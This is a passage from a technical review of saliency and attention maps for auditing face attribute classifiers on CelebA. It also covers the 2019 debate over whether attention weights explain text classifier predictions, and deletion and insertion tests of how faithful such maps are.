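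As with eyeglasses, results from the other saliency methods count against the strongest version of the claim. For faces predicted not to be bald, the energy is 0.141 with HiResCAM and 0.158 with element-wise Grad-CAM. A blank map scores 0 and no map scores more than 1, so at least 14 percent of the HiResCAM maps were not blank. These methods also highlight the mouth for common answers, whatever the attribute. That could be another near-constant contribution, or the mouth could be a sign of gender, which would help to predict many attributes. The averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

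The maps therefore indicate only that, for common answers, the expected region gives the unadjusted network little positive evidence, and that the bias probably supplies much of the logit.

The reweighted network has more sensible maps and misses only 2.5 percent of bald faces, compared with 19.1 percent for the unadjusted network. But it wrongly calls 3.2 percent of other faces bald, compared with 0.5 percent. At the frequency of baldness in CelebA, its overall error rate would be about 3.2 percent, compared with 0.9 percent, so an auditor who ranked the two by accuracy would choose the unadjusted network, despite its almost empty maps.

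### Overlap with the map for "male"

Serianni and colleagues measured how similar the map for each attribute is to the map for "male". They trained their 20 ResNet-50 networks on part of CelebAMask-HQ and computed the heatmap score on photographs kept out of training. The score ranged from 0.63 for "black hair" to 0.94 for "wearing lipstick", and it generally rose with the correlation between the network's predictions for the attribute and for "male". The trend was similar for EfficientNetV2, a different type of convolutional network.

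| Attribute | Correlation with "male" (size only) | Heatmap score |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

No attribute scored below 0.63. Maps of faces share a bright centre, so the useful part of the scale probably starts near that value rather than at zero. If so, the score of 0.65 for wavy hair is weak evidence of any link with gender, but the 0.94 for lipstick is still striking.

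The maps for lipstick highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Their mask scores were close to those for "male", with only a slightly higher score for the mouth. The lipstick audit proposed earlier makes the same comparison with a different score, and this result suggests that these networks might well fail its ten-point margin. Serianni and colleagues think the networks rely less on the mouth because lipstick is strongly correlated with gender. If they are right, the maps correctly show which regions the networks use, though *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that people may call such maps bad.

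Accuracy by group complicates this explanation. Across 17 attributes with matching masks, Serianni and colleagues found no strong relationship between the mask score and worst-group accuracy, unlike on Waterbirds, the artificial bird dataset. Lipstick had a low mask score but a moderately high worst-group accuracy. They left out any group with less than 1 percent of the test images, which almost certainly excludes men with lipstick. The remaining groups include women without lipstick, and the gender rule would get all of them wrong. The networks must also use something else, such as the lips themselves or other makeup. The maps and accuracy figures are more consistent with a network that combines gender with more direct evidence than with one that ignores the lips.

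The result for "mustache" shows why an auditor should also split the scores by group. Nearly all the moustaches in CelebA are on men, but most men don't have one. On faces labelled "not male", the overlap between the two maps was 0.94. On faces labelled "male", it was 0.84 with a moustache and 0.82 without. Serianni and colleagues conclude that the networks rely heavily on gender to rule out a moustache on a woman, and less so when the face is a man's.

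That strategy would be efficient and would rarely cause an error in CelebA. It would be a problem for a woman with visible facial hair, but the dataset has too few photographs of such women to measure the effect. Readers cannot tell from the overall score of 0.90 that the networks treat the two groups differently.

A high overlap doesn't always mean that gender affects the prediction. "Eyeglasses" scored 0.86 although its correlation with "male" is low. Serianni and colleagues think this is because useful evidence for both attributes is around the eyes, and they support this explanation with a retraining experiment. Blond and wavy hair have similar correlations with "male" but different overlap, mainly because the maps for blond hair put more weight around the eyes. The researchers suspect that an unlabelled cue goes with both blond hair and gender, but they also suggest that inconsistent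 labels for wavy hair may make its maps less useful.

### Gender models trained on two datasets

Sarridis and colleagues used FaceX to compare a gender model trained on CelebA with one trained on FairFace, a dataset of 108,000 photographs designed to be balanced by gender and race. They tested both on CelebAMask-HQ, after removing its photographs from the CelebA training data. They chose five regions connected with the attributes that most often go with gender in CelebA, and checked where each ranked among the 19 regions.

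| Region | Rank, CelebA model | Rank, FairFace model |
|---|---|---|
| Lips | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 3 | 6 |
| Earrings | 6 | 4 |
| Skin | 7 | 7 |
| Hair | 18 | 16 |

They conclude that FaceX identified four of the five expected biases in the CelebA model and that the FairFace model doesn't share them. The results for the lips support this well, but those for the other regions don't, because skin has the same rank in both models, and earrings and hair rank slightly higher in the FairFace model.

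Chance could also explain part of the result. If the ranks were random, four or more of the five regions would be in the top seven about 4 percent of the time, and three or more, as in the FairFace model, about 24 percent of the time. Both figures are somewhat too low, because "lips" covers more than one of the 19 regions and can take the better of their ranks. With only one model per dataset, it is also unclear how much the ranks would change if training were repeated.

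The models may use hair more than its low rank suggests, because FaceX averages activation over a region's area, which favours small regions. If hair covers 30 percent of a picture with an average activation of 0.2, and the lips cover 1 percent with an average of 0.9, the lips rank far higher, but the hair contains more than six times as much of the map's weight. Proportional energy would rank the hair higher. Both orders are valid, but an audit should specify whether it measures where the map is most intense or where most of its weight lies.

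Sarridis and colleagues also found high activation on earrings, necklaces and eyeglasses in the FairFace model. Jewellery can still correlate with gender in a dataset balanced by gender and race, so the model may have learned to use it as a shortcut.

Other audits of CelebA-trained gender models found partly similar results. The maps in Serianni and colleagues' study were strongest on the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and weaker on the nose and hair. John and colleagues, who used occlusion rather than Grad-CAM, found that the corners of the eyes mattered most, although they had expected the mouth, jaw and cheeks to matter most. The studies used different networks, maps and scores, so it is hard to tell whether the models really use different cues.

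### An audit of "attractive"

Park and He used Grad-CAM maps to study whether a model that predicts the "attractive" label treats men and women of different ages differently. They divided the faces into four groups using CelebA's "young" and "male" labels. In each group, they took the 64 photographs with the highest predicted probability of "attractive" and averaged their maps.

| Group | Where the average map is strongest | Accuracy |
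|---|---|---|
| Young women | Centre of the face, around the nose and mouth | 81.2% |
| Older women | Along the nose towards the mouth | 80.3% |
| Young men | Forehead and mouth | 77.2% |
| Older men | Upper forehead | 92.0% |

Park and He don't claim that the model judges women by the centre of the face and older men by the forehead, though the pattern could suggest it. They call the analysis exploratory and say that the 64 top-scoring photographs are selected examples, not representative of the whole group. The comparison between young women and older men changes both age and gender, so it can't isolate the effect of either. They also note that a difference in location doesn't by itself show harm.

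The way they trained the network adds another limit. They took a ResNet-18 that had already learned to recognise everyday objects and trained only its last layer. Every photograph therefore gets the same set of weights for "attractive", and Grad-CAM uses those weights for every map. The maps for older men and young women can differ only because the feature maps differ, for instance because a receding hairline activates other features than a fringe does. The network has no separate standard for each group, but it could still favour one group, because a single set of weights can give higher scores to features that are more common in that group.

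The high accuracy for older men doesn't show that the model works well for them either. Few of them are labelled "attractive", so a model can reach high accuracy by usually predicting "no". Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks faces with the label above those without it, was 0.40 for older men and 0.95 for young women. Park and He note that this measure also depends on how common the label is, so the gap doesn't prove that the model is worse at ranking older men. Still, with average precision this low, the 64 top-scoring older men may include many faces without the label, and their average map may partly reflect the model's mistakes.

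### What location leaves out

Because maps show only location, none of these scores can distinguish colour, texture or shape within a region. A gender model that depends on blond hair and one that depends on long hair could have identical maps and scores. The eye corners in John and colleagues' gender model are equally ambiguous. They suspected eye makeup, which is common among celebrities, and a few photographs of people with and without makeup supported this. But the model could also be using eyelashes, wrinkles or the shape of the eyelid, which are in the same place.

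FaceX tries to fill this gap by showing image patches. It divides each photograph into small squares, adds up the map's weight in each square within a given region, and displays the squares with the highest totals across the test set. If the top twenty hair patches are all blond, the auditor can hypothesize that the model relies on blond hair in particular. But those patches may also share a length, a texture or a kind of lighting, and they don't show which feature the model uses.

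In the expression study, Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained three types of network to recognise facial expressions and averaged the maps for children, adults and people aged 60 or over. The maps varied a lot between expressions but little between age groups. Yet one network, ConvNeXt, had an F1 score of 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for older people. It often mistook neutral older faces for sad or angry ones, perhaps because it treated wrinkles and folds as part of an expression. A map that highlights the forehead doesn't show whether the network is responding to a frown or to a permanent crease.

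They then retrained the network with more weight on underrepresented ages, and its score for older people rose to 0.81. They suggest that a change in the regions it used was key to the improvement. Their results only partly support this, because the largest gain was for neutral faces, and the average map for "neutral" stayed largely the same. The network may have learned to interpret the same regions differently, which no score based on location could detect. All the older faces also came from a single dataset, so some of the remaining differences between age groups may be due to differences between datasets.

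## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

Some auditors skip saliency methods and use a network's attention weights, assuming that the parts of the input with the highest weights produced the answer. Three papers tested this assumption on text classifiers in 2019, and researchers still disagree about what the results mean. Those papers studied weights on words rather than image patches, but the same question arises when an attention map highlights the mouth in a photograph.

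### Moving the attention to other words

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction. They tested both properties on seven yes-or-no classification tasks, with texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, and on tasks that involve answering questions or comparing two sentences.

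In their models, an encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, $h_t$. The attention layer gives each word a weight, $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to one. For a yes-or-no task, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

where $\theta$ holds the final layer's weights and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and carries information along, so $h_t$ can also contain information about other words. For comparison, Jain and Wallace used a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

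"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with the gradient for each word and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. The table gives average rank correlations for some of the tasks.

| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Single sentences from reviews (negative) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
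| Baseball or hockey (baseball) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Questions that need two facts from a story | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

Across all tasks, the correlation with gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for the LSTM and from 0.50 to 0.79 for the simple encoder. Part of this gap comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so with the simple encoder, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by the sensitivity of its own representation. The two rankings therefore tend to agree by construction. With the LSTM, a word also affects the output through the representations of other words, which have their own attention weights.

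To test the second property, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The typical change in the prediction was often small, even when one word had originally had most of the weight. They then searched for an alternative pattern $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original:

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

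JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 for patterns that share no words. The search often found alternatives close to this maximum. For one negative film review, the original attention emphasised "waste" and the alternative emphasised "was", but the model gave a probability of 0.01 with both. Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them identify the disease. Moving the attention away from those words changed the prediction.

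### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whatever information the encoder has put into those inputs. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their four datasets had five or ten possible answers per text.

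One study of recurrent models that weight whole sentences compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. Only the first removal changed the decision in 7.6 to 12.2 percent of the texts, depending on the dataset, and only the random removal changed it in less than 3 percent. The highest weight is therefore more informative than a random choice. But in 84.2 to 89.6 percent of the texts neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

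Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the decision changed. They ordered the items by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to that weight, or by the product of the two, which is close to the "contribution" described earlier. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

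Repetition explains some of the unchanged decisions, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. But repetition affects every order, so it doesn't explain why gradients did better than attention. The encoder seems to matter more. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and sooner still with no encoder, where attention generally did at least as well as gradients. The recurrent encoders apparently spread the evidence from a few words over the representations of many.

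### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but raised two objections to the search for alternative attention patterns. One is that a prediction can have more than one explanation. A model can combine 179 words into a single score in many ways, and the existence of other ways doesn't make the one it used false or meaningless.

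The other objection is that attention weights are not a separate part that researchers can swap at will, because the model learned to compute them together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. They concede that their alternatives may be unlikely under the model's attention layer.

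Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs. The table gives F1 scores for the positive class on the four datasets they kept to the end.

| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM trained to have different attention | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
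| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" compares an LSTM that learns its attention weights with one that gives every word the same fixed weight. On two news datasets, fixing the weights lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The paper drops both datasets because a task that the model performs about as well without learned attention can't fairly test whether attention explains predictions. It treats the sentence dataset as borderline.

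Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models that differed only in their random seeds. Attention varied little between models on the sentence dataset but widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different patterns Jain and Wallace found for this group less surprising.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tests an LSTM's attention weights by freezing them and using them in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The simpler model did better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful.

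**Adversarially trained attention.** They trained a second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the difference between the two models' predictions, KL is another measure of how far apart two patterns are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Unlike the patterns that Jain and Wallace made by hand, these came from one model that worked on every text. The selected models scored about as well as the originals. Their predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, while the divergence between the attention patterns was 0.405 to 0.514. When $\lambda$ was zero, it was only 0.043 to 0.098.

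The adversaries were less extreme than the handmade patterns, and their weights were poor guides for the word-by-word model on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention does learn something meaningful about the words in ordinary training. However, the weights in the last row of the table came from adversaries trained with a higher $\lambda$ than those in the third row. On the diabetes data, the stronger adversary's F1 score dropped to 0.690, so its weights may be poor partly because it was a worse model. The result for film reviews is more convincing, because the stronger adversary still scored 0.905 there.

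That result also supports the case against treating attention weights as explanations. The adversary classified film reviews as well as the original model, although it attended to words that are of little use by themselves. It must have relied on the representations of those words, into which the encoder had mixed information from other words. Its attention map would therefore mislead anyone who used it to identify which words drove the predictions. The frozen-weights test can't rule this out for an ordinary model, since it measures how useful the weights are to a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their adversaries should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights hesitate.

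Developers can train a model so that its attention weights don't reveal its reliance on a forbidden cue, according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022).

### What follows when two patterns give one prediction

The same result can arise in several ways, with different consequences for an attention map. Suppose a film review contains the words "waste", "boring" and "the", and each word's value is the score the model would give if it put all its attention on that word.

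If the values are −4, −4 and 0, the model has two equally good pieces of evidence. The attention weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) both give a score of −4. Each set of weights correctly describes how the model reached that score when it used them. A reader would be wrong only if they inferred that the review would have seemed positive without "waste".

If the encoder has copied the evidence into every representation, the values are −4, −4 and −4, so even a pattern with all its weight on "the" gives −4. The reader wants the map to show which word supplied the evidence, but here the weights show only which representation the model used.

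A large change in the score can also have little effect on the probability. If "waste" has a value of −10 and "boring" has a value of −5, moving all the attention from "waste" to "boring" changes the score from −10 to −5, but raises the probability only from about 0.00005 to 0.007. Jain and Wallace's search would accept this change because the difference in probability is below 0.01. An auditor who repeats the experiment on a face classifier should compare logits instead of probabilities.

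If two attention patterns produce the same prediction, the model didn't need the original pattern to reach its answer, though that pattern may still have contributed. Calling attention only *an* explanation doesn't justify trusting the map when the encoder has mixed information between words, because one explanation among several still has to be true. To find out whether the highlighted words affected the prediction, a researcher has to change the words themselves and see how the score responds.

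Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to remove the problem mathematically. When there are more inputs than the value vectors can distinguish, other attention weights must exist that give the same output. In a common vision transformer, each head has 197 tokens and value vectors of 64 numbers. Keeping the head's output the same and the weights summing to one imposes at most 65 independent conditions, so the 197 weights can change in at least 132 independent directions without affecting the output.

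Their remedy, called efficient attention, subtracts the part of an attention pattern that has no effect on the output, so all patterns with the same output leave the same remainder. When they repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial experiment, the original and adversarial patterns had nearly the same efficient attention wherever the predictions were close.

Suppose three words have values of 1, −1 and 0. The attention patterns (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.86, 0.01, 0.13) both give an output of 0.85, and both have the same efficient pattern, (0.76, −0.09, 0.33). Naim and Asher state that efficient weights can't be negative, but the second weight here is −0.09. The third word gets a weight of 0.33 even though its value of zero contributes nothing to the output. Efficient attention gives one pattern for each output, but that pattern doesn't measure importance.

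### Whether gradients can be the standard

Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth, but they report that these two measures agree with each other better than either agrees with the LSTM's attention, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on average. However, the two measures may share a weakness. Both test one word at a time, so, like occlusion maps, they can miss evidence that appears twice.

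According to Bibal and colleagues, *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five established explanation methods and found only slight agreement, even among the established methods. It concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion for judging an explanation, which contradicts the one point on which Jain and Wallace agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter.

A rank correlation can also be misleadingly low. The film reviews average 179 words, which form 15,931 pairs. If ten words matter and the other 169 don't, 89 percent of the pairs contain only unimportant words. Two measures that put the ten important words first and in the same order, but order the rest at random, would have a correlation of only about 0.11. The same happens with a face map on a 14 by 14 grid when most cells cover skin or background that hardly affects the answer. An auditor who compares two maps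 should therefore also check how many of their top cells match.

More useful evidence comes from Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, who worked out what several methods measure in a transformer with one layer. One of them, LIME, replaces random sets of words with a blank token and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. With a single attention head, its value for a word is approximately proportional to

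$$\alpha_t (w \cdot v_t) - \alpha'_t (w \cdot v'_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the word's value vector, $w$ is the final layer's weights, and $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the attention weight and value vector of a blank in the same position. The product $\alpha_t (w \cdot v_t)$ also appears when the gradient is multiplied by the input. An attention map shows only $\alpha_t$, so it leaves out the size and sign of $w \cdot v_t$.

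In this model, disagreement with LIME or gradients is evidence against attention as an explanation, because the formulas show exactly what attention leaves out. The model has no residual connections or further non-linear layers, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the analysis may not apply directly to deeper networks. When two methods disagree about a deep network, either or both could be wrong.

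### Choosing a method for a purpose

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why researchers use attention to explain predictions at all. Most papers in the dispute are about which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and the implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed to identify those inputs, and they usually follow the whole computation from the input to the chosen output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step in the middle. Convenience is not a strong reason to use attention either, since computing a gradient takes one extra line of code and one backward pass through the network.

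A face audit has the same purpose, so the argument applies to it. But a method designed for a task can still do it badly, as the conflicting Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for "attractive" showed. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable. They also think attention is worth studying for other purposes, such as finding out what a particular head does.

Bibal and colleagues give two reasons not to abandon attention. The model already computes the weights, so it would be convenient if they also explained its predictions, and the dispute has led researchers to develop more faithful kinds of attention. Some researchers train the encoder to keep the representations of different words distinct, which directly addresses the mixing problem.

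Part of the disagreement in 2019 came from assumptions that neither side stated. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that Jain and Wallace assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, while Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse either assumption, and face classifiers illustrate why the second is doubtful. A network that detects lipstick and one that mostly uses gender would agree on most CelebA photographs, but their attention maps should differ. An adversarial model with different attention therefore does not prove that either model's attention is unfaithful to that model.

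Jacovi and Goldberg also consider the search for counterexamples unproductive. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the 2019 results fit that proposal. Attention was more informative when the encoder processed each word separately, and in the diabetes cases in which a few words decided the answer, than when a recurrent encoder had spread the evidence over a long text.

How well attention explains predictions also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues report that changing the learned weights seriously harms performance in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, where attention also agrees better with other measures of importance. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, attention acts more like a gate that lets each word through to some degree. Attention in transformers also follows grammatical relations, which can help explain how a model works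 in general but doesn't explain a particular decision.

### How recent papers use the arguments

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, overstates the agreement by calling it a consensus that attention maps provide at least one explanation of a model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a court case, uses the same defence more carefully. It also tests whether removing the sentences with the highest attention changes the predictions.

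Other researchers use attention weights as one part of an explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) seeks to build the weights into established explanation methods, and cites the earlier approach of multiplying them by gradients. Combining them in this way uses the information that attention contains while making up for what the weights omit.

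Work on language models has mostly added reasons for caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word. When the model was likely to use the word anyway, attention on the word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention on "do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. Averaging over heads and layers could have hidden a difference in a few heads, but the averaged map would not have helped explain the failures. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the 2019 findings and concludes that raw attention weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance.

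### What carries over to face classifiers

The correlations and removal counts from 2019 can't be applied directly to image models because they depend on the encoder, and Jain and Wallace limit their main conclusions to recurrent encoders. But the underlying problem affects any network that mixes information between positions before computing attention. A vision transformer mixes all the patches in every layer, so its later attention maps have the same weakness as attention over an LSTM. In a convolutional network with a spatial attention map, the mixing is strongest between neighbouring cells, as in the text models that combined only neighbouring words. The map may therefore identify roughly the right area even if it is wrong about the exact cell.

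The uniqueness argument applies fully to self-attention, because each head adds up its weighted value vectors and many attention patterns give the same sum. It applies less directly to spatial attention, where the network multiplies the features in each cell by that cell's weight and passes the cells on separately. Changing a cell's weight changes what the later layers receive, unless the features there are zero. Those layers can still produce the same prediction, but there may be no other map with exactly the same effect.

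Predicting forty attributes instead of one only slightly reduces the freedom to change attention weights without changing the predictions. Suppose a network makes all its predictions from one weighted sum over 196 patches. Keeping the forty logits fixed and the weights summing to one imposes at most 41 conditions, so the weights could still change in at least 155 independent directions.

An auditor with access to the training data can easily adapt the uniform-weights test by retraining the network with a constant spatial attention map and comparing the accuracy. The closest published figures for CelebA come from Fukui and colleagues, whose network with attention was only 0.38 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-101. The comparison is imperfect because their attention branch also changes how the network trains. Still, by Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, a gain this small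 makes face attributes a borderline case, in which the network may hardly need the attention that the auditor wants to use as an explanation.

Attention can do better than a saliency method on images. In a deletion test on photographs of Mexican buildings, where lower scores are better, Ayyar and colleagues found that attention rollout scored 0.345 and Grad-CAM 0.414. Their own method, which multiplies attention by gradients and filters the result, scored 0.282. All three maps came from a vision transformer, but Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so the ranking could differ for a ResNet trained on faces.

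## Testing a map by removing regions and by randomising the model

The scores that Ayyar and colleagues reported for rollout and Grad-CAM come from a deletion test. If a map ranks the regions of a photograph correctly, covering the top-ranked regions should quickly weaken the classifier's answer. A randomisation check keeps the photograph unchanged and replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Researchers use both tests to find unfaithful maps, but either test can reject a faithful map or accept an unfaithful one.

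### Deletion and insertion, step by step

For a face attribute, a deletion test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for the answer the classifier gave, "yes" or "no", and rank the patches of the photograph from most to least important.
2. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record the probability of that answer.
3. Cover the top-ranked patch with a fill, such as black or the average colour, and record the probability again.
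4. Cover the next patch, and continue until nothing is visible. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and lower is better.

If $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the probabilities after each of $n$ equal steps, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

Suppose a photograph has four patches, and a map for "wearing lipstick" ranks them mouth, eyes, hair, background. The table gives the probability of "yes" when the auditor covers the patches in this order and in reverse.

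| Patches covered | Mouth first | Background first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the mouth is removed first, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Their sum is 1.10, which divided by four gives an area of 0.275. When the background is removed first, the area is about 0.74.

An insertion test starts from the fully covered photograph and uncovers the patches in the map's order, so a larger area is better. Uncovering only the mouth gives the same picture as covering the background, hair and eyes. The insertion curve is therefore the right-hand column read from bottom to top, and its area is also 0.74. With the same fill, an auditor who has run the deletion test in both orders already has the insertion score. Some papers report the difference between the insertion and deletion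 areas, here about 0.46, as a single faithfulness score.

For a local attribute, most of this area has little to do with the expected region. A mouth fills so few cells of a ResNet's final grid that, if the map is correct, the whole mouth has been removed after about 5 percent of the steps. The rest of the curve shows how the classifier behaves on a face without a mouth. Poolpol and colleagues also report the area over the first 30 percent of steps, and a lipstick audit could reasonably stop even earlier.

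The removal test can also fail when the predicted answer is a common one. A classifier that relies on its bias for "not bald" may still predict "not bald" when the whole picture is covered. The curve then stays high whatever order the regions are removed in, so the test can't separate good maps from bad ones. Recording logits instead of probabilities helps only if the logit still changes as regions are removed.

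### How attention maps have scored

None of the recent comparisons used a face attribute classifier. The networks classified everyday objects, buildings, factory products or breast scans, so any conclusion about faces is an inference. In the closest test on faces, John and colleagues darkened the bright parts of their average maps, but they were comparing ways of aligning maps, not attention with other methods.

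Su and Luo tested a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by setting its 196 patches to zero one at a time. The table shows the difference between the two areas, so higher is better. BiCAM, their own method, keeps negative values. AG-CAM, an earlier method, combines attention with gradients.

| Photographs | Rollout | Relevance propagation | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.2685 | 0.3404 | 0.3691 | 0.3824 |
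| VOC, two classes of object | 0.1481 | 0.4030 | 0.4270 | 0.4626 |
| COCO, two classes of object | 0.1805 | 0.3980 | 0.4141 | 0.4410 |

Rollout does worst everywhere, and it falls much further behind on photographs with two classes of object. Its map is the same whichever object the auditor asks about, so it can't be right for both. A face classifier with forty outputs resembles the two-class case more than the ImageNet case, so rollout would probably do badly on faces too.

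Su and Luo have an interest in BiCAM doing well because it is their own method, and its lead over AG-CAM is small. When they covered the most important ImageNet patches first, BiCAM did slightly worse than AG-CAM, with an area of 0.1654 compared with 0.1607. Its advantage comes from the lowest-ranked patches, where keeping negative values helps to order those that matter least or oppose the answer. They don't seem to have tuned the method to this score, though, because using all twelve layers instead of the last eight would have raised the VOC result to 0.4746.

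Ayyar and colleagues report better results for attention. They compared methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using another measure that contrasts the two orders of removal. AttnLRP, the relevance method designed for transformers, scored 8.69. Their filtered attention, which keeps only unusually high weights, scored 8.33 when multiplied by gradients and 8.05 without any information about the class. A random map scored 0.02. The version with gradients scored slightly higher than AttnLRP on the Mexican buildings (0.92 to 0.90) and on a set of busy everyday scenes (0.30 to 0.26).

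The researchers are again testing their own method, and its lead on the buildings is tiny compared with the variation between photographs. But the score of 8.05 is hard to dismiss, because it comes from attention weights alone. However, ImageNet photographs usually contain one main object. On the busy scenes, the version without class information scored only 0.075, a quarter of the score for the version with gradients. Filtering seems to remove much of the noise from attention, but it can't make a shared map specific to one output.

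Poolpol and colleagues tried to separate these two effects using their breast scans. They made each gradient method class-free by averaging its maps over the three possible diagnoses. In a deletion test, where lower is better, a random order scored 0.512, attention in the last layer 0.407 and rollout 0.413. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 in its usual form but 0.475 after averaging, so much of its advantage came from explaining a specific diagnosis. This makes attention look better as a general guide to what a transformer uses, but it is of little help to an auditor who has to distinguish the evidence for lipstick from the evidence for "male".

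### Whether the method should match the network

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) propose in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that a map is more faithful when its method reads the operations the network uses to make its decision. Rollout reads the attention matrices of a vision transformer directly, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. They paired each of four networks with the method that suited it and tested them on images of silicon wafers with nine defect labels. They then repeated the test with a blurred fill, and on MVTec, a set of photographs of factory products. The table gives deletion areas, so lower is better.

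| Network and method | Wafers, zero fill | Wafers, blurred fill | MVTec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet-18 with spatial attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Rollout is far ahead in the first column, and it kept this lead in all three training runs. With the blurred fill it is nearly last. On MVTec it has the worst deletion score, even though its maps there were the most plausible. They overlapped best with the defects that people had marked, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps.

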